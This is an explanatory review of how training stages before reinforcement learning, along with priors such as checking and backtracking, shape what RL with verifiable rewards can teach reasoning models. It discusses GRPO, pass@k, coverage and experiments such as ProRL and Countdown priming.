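# How training before reinforcement learning shapes which reasoning skills generalise

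## How reasoning models are trained and how their generalisation is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually train one in stages. The model first learns to predict ordinary text, then often a smaller, better selection of text, and then learns to imitate worked solutions. Finally, it is trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. RL works much better on some models than on others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied identical RL to two models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores,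 but Qwen-2.5-3B finished at about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. Because both runs used the same puzzles, reward and algorithm, the difference in results came from differences between the models that existed before RL.

### The stages before reinforcement learning

Pretraining has only one objective, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which falls as the model assigns more probability to the actual next token. The data is very large and varied. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. No labels mark which passages contain good reasoning. The more common a way of working through problems is in the text, the more often the model learns to produce it.

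Mid-training usually keeps the pretraining objective but narrows the data. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and proposes one; the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with extra code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text mixed into the general data. Mid-training is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, so its length can vary widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion.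 Mid-training was therefore 40% as large as pretraining for SmolLM3 and about 2.5% as large for Olmo 3 7B. Both mid-training counts include the training that lengthens the model's context.

This makes the word "base" ambiguous. Strictly, a base model is one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. But Olmo 3 Base has also been through mid-training and a long-context stage, and two "base" models from different families may have been trained quite differently before fine-tuning.

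Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written example solutions. The loss is again cross-entropy, but computed only on the reply. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a complete training sequence for OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters from an earlier generation of the Olmo family. The mid-trained checkpoint goes through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. RL comes last, with a first round on a mixture of mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, and a second on mathematics alone.

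The starting model is the checkpoint on which RL begins. For OLMo 2 1B, four earlier training stages produced this checkpoint, whereas Gandhi and colleagues ran RL directly on base models.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In this stage the model writes its own answers, with no worked solution to copy. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The standard algorithm in research on open models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs no such network because it compares answers to the same problem with one another.

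One step goes like this. The model samples a group of G answers to a problem. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The original DeepSeekMath work used a learned reward model to score answers. With verifiable rewards, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, as formulated in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

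Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

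Now suppose all eight are wrong. Every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations avoid dividing zero by zero by preventing the denominator from falling below a small positive number, as the formula in *OR Else* (2026) does. All eight advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing about the problem from the computation used on these attempts, even if one came close to the correct answer. A group in which every answer is correct gives no signal either.

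In the version of GRPO that scores only the outcome, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which step earned the reward. If a correct answer includes a line that checks the arithmetic, the check becomes more probable along with everything else in the answer, including any pointless detours. Over many groups, the steps that persist are those that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

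Clipping and a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty both limit how much RL changes the model. Clipping limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving a token's probability away from what it was when the model sampled the answer. It does little to prevent slow drift over thousands of updates, so many recipes add the KL penalty, which compares the tuned model with a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model. The penalty is zero where the two models give a token the same probability and grows as they diverge, so moving away from the reference is worthwhile only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.01 in the OLMo 2 1B recipe. Some developers drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, following an earlier recipe called DAPO. Even without the penalty, the starting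 model still influences training, because RL learns from sampled answers and the first samples all come from that model.

Gandhi and colleagues used PPO for their Countdown runs, with four samples per puzzle. They chose PPO because they found it more stable, and they report anecdotally that other algorithms performed similarly.

### Pass@k and coverage

Whether RL has taught a model something new depends partly on how one counts successes. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves some problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

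1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.01, the same model has a 1% chance of finding a correct answer in one attempt, a 14.9% chance in 16 attempts and a 99.997% chance in 1,024. The figure for 16 attempts is also the chance that a GRPO group of 16 contains a correct answer to this problem, so about 85% of such groups would give no signal.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator that later work has adopted. For each problem, they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives pass@k. Putting c/n into the simpler formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average,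 because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it lowers the result.

Coverage is the share of problems a model can solve within a given number of samples, measured by pass@k at large k. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in coverage. For example, a model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 16, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores above 99.9%.

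Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess from scratch and found that RL on chess puzzles affected the two measures differently. Pass@1 rose substantially. Pass@16 also rose in the smallest model in their sweep (20 million parameters), but in the larger ones (up to 680 million) it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. The larger models had therefore become more reliable, but they could solve few additional puzzles within 16 attempts.

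Coverage needs careful interpretation, though. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model that gives every sequence some non-zero probability will solve every problem if it has unlimited samples. In their most striking case, the tiny model Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27% of a sample of MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem to 57% with 10,000. They checked only the final answers, and a model can hit many short numerical answers by luck in 10,000 attempts. A lucky guess is far less likely to pass the tests for competitive programming problems, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any of these with the same number of attempts.

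Few benchmarks allow a model's intermediate steps to be checked, but *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses synthetic problems in which a program can verify every step. It counts an answer as correct only if the steps are correct too, so a model gets no credit for reaching the right answer through wrong steps.

Sampling temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, also affects the results. Chen and colleagues found that one model with 679 million parameters did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A model can therefore score lower than another at large k just because its temperature was too low.

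### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, which follows from doubling. The rule n² − n + 2 fits the same three numbers but gives 14 next. Because both rules fit the data, the choice between them comes from a preference the learner already had.

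In a language model it has several sources. One is the architecture. A transformer, the standard design, performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it handles long calculations more easily when it writes out the steps than when it answers directly. Another is the training data, since a model trained on many bare answers is more likely to give bare answers. A third is the objective. Imitation penalises every departure from the example solution, while a 0/1 reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The fourth is the set of probabilities the starting model already gives to different ways of tackling a problem when RL begins, which Zhang and colleagues call priors.

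The main subject from here on is the starting model's habits. These come partly from its pretraining data and objectives, but they are already in place when RL begins. They determine which of the many possible correct solutions the model samples, and RL can reinforce only the solutions it samples. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen and Llama were trained with the same RL data and objective, so their starting habits are the obvious candidate explanation for the difference in results. But the two models also differ in design, so comparing them can't establish that the habits were the cause. That requires experiments that change the habits and hold everything else fixed.

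### Four kinds of generalisation

A model that improves on its training problems may not improve on other problems. "Generalisation" covers at least four different tests of whether it does, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest way to test generalisation is to give a model harder problems of the same type as those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem needs. In one experiment, they pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 20.

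Another test changes a problem's wording but keeps its logic. For example, a problem about 12 adult lions and 7 elephant calves in a zoo can become one about 12 primary schools and 7 high schools in a city that requires the same calculation. Zhang and colleagues generate both versions from a single graph of quantities and dependencies, so they know that the structure is identical. If a model solves the zoo version but fails the school version, its skill depends on the vocabulary.

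Some tests require a model to combine skills it already has in new ways. For example, a model may have learned to calculate percentage discounts and to convert pounds to kilograms, but only in separate problems. Asking it for the discounted price per kilogram of something sold by the pound tests whether it can combine the two. This kind of test is harder to define because it overlaps with tests on harder problems. A longer problem is also a new arrangement of familiar steps. A useful distinction is between tests that add more steps of a kind the model has already chained together and tests that combine skills it has never used together in one solution.

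The most ambitious test of generalisation uses a new domain, such as questions about contract law after RL on mathematics. Such tasks are out-of-domain, meaning that they come from a subject or task type that the RL problems did not include. Researchers define domains very differently. DeepSeekMath's RL used questions related to MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper treats those two benchmarks, answered in written steps, as in-domain and every other test as out-of-domain, although the other tests are also mathematics, some of it in Chinese. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, which is decent evidence of transfer between mathematics tests but almost no evidence of transfer to a subject like contract law.

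## Why reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already produce

Many researchers argue that RL with verifiable rewards can only amplify abilities the model already has, because it learns only from answers that the model samples. Training raises the probability of the sampled answers that earn a reward, so on this view a starting model that cannot produce a correct solution will not learn one this way.

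Both premises follow from how GRPO works. The conclusion is less secure, because "cannot produce" could mean either that the correct answer starts out so improbable that even ideal training would leave it rare, or that it is too rare to turn up in a training run of practical length.

### The ideal limit and the sampling limit

Suppose training with a KL penalty ran until it reached the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. The probability of each answer would then be

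p* ∝ p₀ · exp(r/β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is its reward and β is the penalty's coefficient. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

If r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A correct answer that starts at a probability of 0.01 then rises to about 0.995. One that starts at 0.000001 reaches only about 0.02, and one that starts at zero stays at zero.

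Published recipes often use a smaller β, which makes this limit much looser. DeepSeekMath uses 0.04, at which a 0/1 reward would give a factor of about 70 billion, enough to make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. Without the penalty, the limit applies only to answers with a probability of exactly zero.

The sampling limit is usually tighter than the limit set by β. As in the earlier example, a behaviour that appears in 1 answer out of 100 turns up in about 15% of groups of 16. If it appears in 1 answer out of 10,000, it turns up in only about 0.16% of groups, so it takes about 625 groups, on average, to get one that contains a success. At β = 0.1 the ideal optimum would raise the probability of that rarer answer to about 0.69, but training may never sample it.

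A single success also gives the model little to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that, while the model's sampling probabilities stay fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reward gradient is at most the square root of the pass rate. For a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is at most 0.01. Averaging over n answers improves it by a factor of √n, so it takes about 10,000 answers to tell reliably which way to change the model.

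### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

If RL only makes a base model more likely to produce answers it can already produce, the base model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem its tuned version solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared these models with versions that another group had tuned using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

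The tuned models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at larger k on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same in code generation and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. On 821 held-out problems from the same benchmark, pass@1 and pass@256 moved in opposite directions:

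| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved, at least once, 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tuned model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the tuned model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the tuned model's 20 was a problem the starting model hadn't solved.

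Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, Yue and colleagues read every response that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. They also found that the tuned model's solutions were already quite probable under the base model, but they tested this on only two problems.

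Later work has found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token but got right after RL. Before RL, the model had already solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL on Qwen3-14B, concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can solve, partly because pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 0.667 to 0.633. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall was equivalent to one problem.

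### Why coverage falls

Amplification explains why a base model catches up, but not why it moves ahead. In an appendix to *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that ideal reweighting with a 0/1 reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below one, so pass@k can't fall at any k. The losses Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from ways real training departs from this ideal.

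A real run reinforces only the correct answers it happens to sample. Probabilities sum to one, so when a common correct solution becomes more likely, a rarer correct solution to the same problem can become less likely. All problems also share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can damage performance on another. The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

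Total coverage can also fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems while Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through RL. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved earlier, so total pass@256 fell.

Wu and colleagues compared which questions models could solve within a fixed number of samples before and after tuning, across many benchmarks. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the tuned models kept 93% to 99% of the questions their starting models could solve. Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the tuned models' successes. In all six comparisons, the tuned model lost more questions than it gained, though sometimes only slightly more. A 14-billion-parameter version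 of Phi-4 gained 16 questions and lost 23 out of 2,950, a difference that another round of sampling might erase.

Training on solutions from outside the model doesn't face the same limit. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset, once by SFT on written solutions and once with DAPO, the RL recipe mentioned earlier. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had better coverage than its base model throughout. A 7-billion-parameter network can evidently acquire more skill than it showed after RL.

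### Tests with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a released model was pretrained on. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined a proof with experiments on models they trained from scratch.

The proof starts from the ideal optimum above. If Q is the total probability the starting model gives to correct answers and a = exp(1/β), then the probability of a correct answer after training is

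aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

This rises with Q and is zero when Q is zero, and the gain can't exceed (a − 1)Q. Ni and colleagues therefore call GRPO "a conservative reweighting scheme". That describes the ideal objective better than it describes GRPO, because the proof leaves out the groups of samples, the division by the standard deviation and the finite length of a training run. The proof therefore establishes only the looser of the two limits.

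The experiments test the limits in practice. The models were transformers with about 45 million parameters, and the tasks used short strings of characters. One operation, traversal, replaces each character with a fixed partner, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. The other, shift, moves the first character to the end, so TSKE3 becomes SKE3T. Each model went through pretraining on 67 million examples, SFT on 2,000 and GRPO on 1,000. Ni and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data came from the kind of task on which they would later test the model:

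| What changes | Familiar tasks | New task | After GRPO, with no new-task examples in pretraining | Gain from GRPO, with some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 or 2 traversals | 3 traversals | 0% | 8 to 39 points |
| Input length | 5 or 6 characters | 7 characters | 0% | up to 21 points |
| Symbols | one alphabet | a second alphabet with the same rules | 0% | up to 30 points |
| Combination | two traversals or two shifts | shift, then traversal | 0% | up to 6 points |

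The last gain is small partly because the model pretrained on data containing 2.5% new combinations solved 75% of them before GRPO. The largest gains came where a model had some ability and plenty of room to improve.

These results fit the amplification argument well, but a reversed version of the depth test complicates it. Ni and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with two or three traversals but none with one. The model scored 0% on single-traversal problems, and GRPO on such problems then raised the score by 6 points. They attribute this gain to single traversals already being part of the longer procedures. The initial score of zero therefore did not mean that the model lacked the ability.

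The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Each GRPO run lasted only 60 steps, with eight answers per problem, and no run moved gradually from easy problems to hard ones. A longer run or a better sequence of problems might have found some of the skills that these short runs missed.

### The starting probabilities do not stay fixed

A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, a function whose outputs are always above zero, so every finite answer has some probability, however small. This makes the strongest version of the argument hard to state. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. With plain softmax sampling, that set includes every problem that has a finite correct answer, as in Brown and colleagues' point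 about unlimited samples. No kind of training, including RL, can expand that boundary.

Evaluations can make an answer seem impossible for a model when it is only unlikely. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability, so some answers could never appear even though the model gave them some probability. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that success is impossible. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is still about 1 in 2,700.

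RL samples from the current model, which changes during training. If the model gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time, and the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), and a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. If training on easier problems that use the same steps first raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the ten-step solution succeeds about 11% of the time, and about 84% of groups contain a success. RL can then begin training on ten-step solutions, even though the model has never been rewarded for one.

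The example assumes that steps learned in short problems work equally well in long ones, which is not always true for real models. Theoretical work has started to identify when such a route exists. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that RL on final answers alone can teach a simplified transformer to combine steps when it starts with only the single steps. The proof holds only up to a critical length, beyond which the gradient is almost flat. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) adds that a correct intermediate step must make the model clearly more likely to reach the right answer. Without this advantage, RL can settle on a worse way of combining the steps. In some cases, whether the advantage exists depends on the quality of the base model.

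In at least one experiment, RL greatly improved a released model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Manufactoria-HAS, a family of synthetic puzzles with 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, the model did not fully solve any problem in 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. This shows that pass@128 can badly underestimate what RL can reach, although it doesn't show that the starting probability of success was zero.

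### ProRL and the dispute over its results

The best-known empirical reply to the amplification argument is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they claim that long enough RL can let a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. Their starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

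ProRL uses GRPO with several changes intended to keep the model exploring. One change periodically resets the reference model, so that the KL penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. The earlier formula shows why this could matter. At β = 0.1, an answer with a one-in-a-million probability rises to a probability of only about 0.02 at the ideal optimum. If that model becomes the new reference, the probability at the next optimum is about 0.998. Resets don't address the sampling limit, though, so the model still has to find the answer before training can reinforce it.

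Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, retested the ProRL model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. They found that the starting model often gave answers in a form the automatic checker did not accept, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters or a fraction in the wrong notation. The ProRL model had trained on Reasoning Gym data and generally used the expected form. Some of its apparent advantage could therefore have come from formatting, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant.

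After these corrections, the starting model matched ProRL at large k on nine puzzle types. On hard graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL kept an advantage on three other types and fell behind on three more. Five of those six are shown here:

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
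|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| One-dimensional ARC (patterns in rows of digits) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |

Whether the first three rows show a new ability depends on the definition. On Boxnet, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to reach the score that ProRL reached with 512, which is 32 times as many, and its score was still rising. On the colouring puzzles, the starting model's success rate rose from almost zero to 90% as attempts increased, so it could already produce most of the correct solutions, but with low probability. For anyone who can run only a few attempts, though, a rise from 0% to 88% is in practice a new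 ability.

Broader results count against any general claim that long RL widens coverage. Over 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, coding, language and factual recall, a later version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model had failed but could no longer solve 175 others. On the 2024 AIME, the earlier version solved 83.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3% for the starting model. These results don't rule out large improvements on particular tasks, because they exclude Reasoning Gym, where ProRL made its clearest gains.

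Training length may not determine whether RL narrows or widens coverage either. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL first narrows coverage by exploiting familiar solutions and later widens it as rarer ones gain probability. Wu and colleagues tracked a 300-step DAPO run that showed the opposite order on the 2025 AIME, where coverage rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through and ended at 66.7%. However, the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the rise is one problem and the fall is two, and 300 steps may be too few to see a later recovery.

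Single-attempt gains are also ambiguous because a model can score higher just by finishing within its token limit more often (*What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026). ProRL cut the average mathematics answer from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, so some of its improvement at k = 1 could have come from finishing more answers.

### The claim that survives

The Manufactoria and graph-colouring results show that RL can teach a model to solve problems it previously failed in a hundred or a few thousand attempts. The claim that RL can never go beyond its starting model is true only for problems that the starting model has exactly zero probability of solving, and there are almost no such problems.

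There is much better evidence that RL can strengthen only behaviour that the current model samples often enough for the run to reward. The starting model therefore determines which problems give any signal in the first hours or weeks of training. Later gains depend on whether each improvement makes another useful behaviour common enough to reward. RL can raise the probability of correct chess moves that are initially unlikely, and in an artificial rewriting task it can combine steps learned in pretraining into longer procedures. Both results depend on the model already being able to produce those moves or steps.

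On this version, pass@k at the start of training indicates which problems RL can use immediately, but it is a poor predictor of where a long run will end. A model that fails all 1,000 attempts at a ten-step problem may be close to learning it if it can already do most of the steps. Another model with the same score may have no partial skill that a reward could strengthen.

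## Checking and backtracking in the starting model

After the same RL training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 60% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to habits that Qwen had before RL and Llama mostly lacked, especially checking results and abandoning failed approaches. To test this, they gave Llama these habits and repeated the RL.

### Four ways of searching for a solution

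Countdown players have to search for the answer because no formula gives it directly. A player can combine four numbers, two at a time, in up to 3,888 ways, most of which miss the target. Gandhi and colleagues look for four behaviours that help with this kind of search. The examples here apply them to the earlier puzzle, whose solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
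|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result against the goal | "30 + 25 − 3 × 4 is 43, which is too high." |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that has failed and trying another | "That won't work, so I'll go back and multiply by 4 at the end." |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate target | "First I'll try to make 8." |
| Backward chaining | Reasoning from the goal back to the starting numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

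These habits matter for RL because they let one answer contain several attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, a model that can recognise failures and make ten independent attempts per answer succeeds about 18% of the time. With four sampled answers per puzzle, as in these runs, the chance that at least one is correct rises from about 8% with single attempts to about 55%. RL then has far more successes to reinforce, even though the model is no better at arithmetic.

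### How the two runs diverged

Each run lasted 250 steps, and an answer could be up to 1,024 tokens long. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, counted how often each behaviour occurred in the answers.

Around step 30 of RL, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It verified and backtracked more often as its scores rose, while Llama rarely showed any of the four behaviours during training. Even before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times Qwen's size. The larger Llama generally showed them more often than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked. These behaviours in Qwen presumably come from its pretraining data, which its developers have not published.

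Qwen's style changed again later in training, when it stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one candidate after another until it found one that worked. It was still searching, but it wrote fewer checks that could be counted. The counts therefore depend partly on how much of its search a model writes out.

### Priming Llama with the missing habits

To separate the effect of the habits from other differences between the models, Gandhi and colleagues used priming, a short fine-tuning on examples of chosen behaviours, before RL. They built seven sets of examples. Five contained backtracking, either alone, with one of the other three behaviours, or with all three. The other two were controls with no reasoning. One left the reasoning blank, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four behaviours.

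Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for the five behaviour sets, solving 1,200 puzzles for each. Its instructions for each set allowed only that set's behaviours. In each set, 1,000 solutions were used for fine-tuning and the other 200 were kept for evaluation.

Priming with backtracking led to large gains under RL in both models, and Llama caught up with Qwen. After either control, Llama finished at roughly 30–35%, about the same as without priming. Extra fine-tuning and longer answers were therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

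In models primed with all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more common, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less common. But when the priming set paired backtracking with only one of the latter two, that behaviour persisted through training. Whether RL preserves a behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on which others the model has. All five behaviour sets included backtracking, so nobody can tell from these runs whether verification alone would have helped Llama.

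One version of the all-behaviours set contained only wrong solutions. Surprisingly, Llama primed on it did as well after RL as Llama primed on the normal set, which included correct solutions. This makes more sense given that even a successful backtracking solution can consist mostly of failed attempts. The priming examples teach the model to notice a failure and try again, and RL then rewards the answers in which this leads to the target.

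In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning with wrong answers could prepare a model for RL, but only if the reasoning was about the right puzzle. When they shuffled their examples so that each puzzle came with the reasoning for a different one, RL made almost no progress. The model had learned false links between puzzles and solutions, and RL did not undo them.

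### Adding the habits through mathematical text

Priming a model on Countdown examples teaches it about Countdown as well as about searching, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to add habits such as backtracking and verification through more general text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to label 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text, and found that both habits were uncommon even there.

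They then made two training sets from OpenWebMath, each with 8.3 million tokens. One came from documents that showed the four behaviours, and the other, the control set, came from documents that showed very little of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote each document as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other, then trained it with RL on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after pretraining on the behaviour-rich set. With the control set, it improved only a little, and its reasoning stayed close to that of the original Llama.

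A Qwen model rewrote both sets, so general exposure to Qwen's writing can't explain the difference. For the behaviour-rich set, but not the control set, the model was instructed to include the target behaviours. Selecting web pages that already contain checking and backtracking, without rewriting them, might have a smaller effect.

Even so, adding the habits Llama lacked took only 8.3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. OctoThinker, covered later, uses mid-training to make Llama models more responsive to RL.

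### Backtracking compared with direct solutions

The priming controls contained no reasoning, so they can't show whether backtracking is better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Cai and colleagues made that comparison using solutions they generated with a fixed number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the solution takes a wrong branch, returns to the last good step and continues from there. A solution with no backtracks goes directly to the answer.

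They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then ran RL. Their starting models were Instruct versions, which the developers had already trained to follow instructions, and their Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, whereas Gandhi and colleagues used three or four. The other two puzzles were Sudoku and ARC-1D, in which the model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a row of digits. The scores after RL for the two models with about 3 billion parameters were:

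| Puzzle | Model | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| ARC-1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
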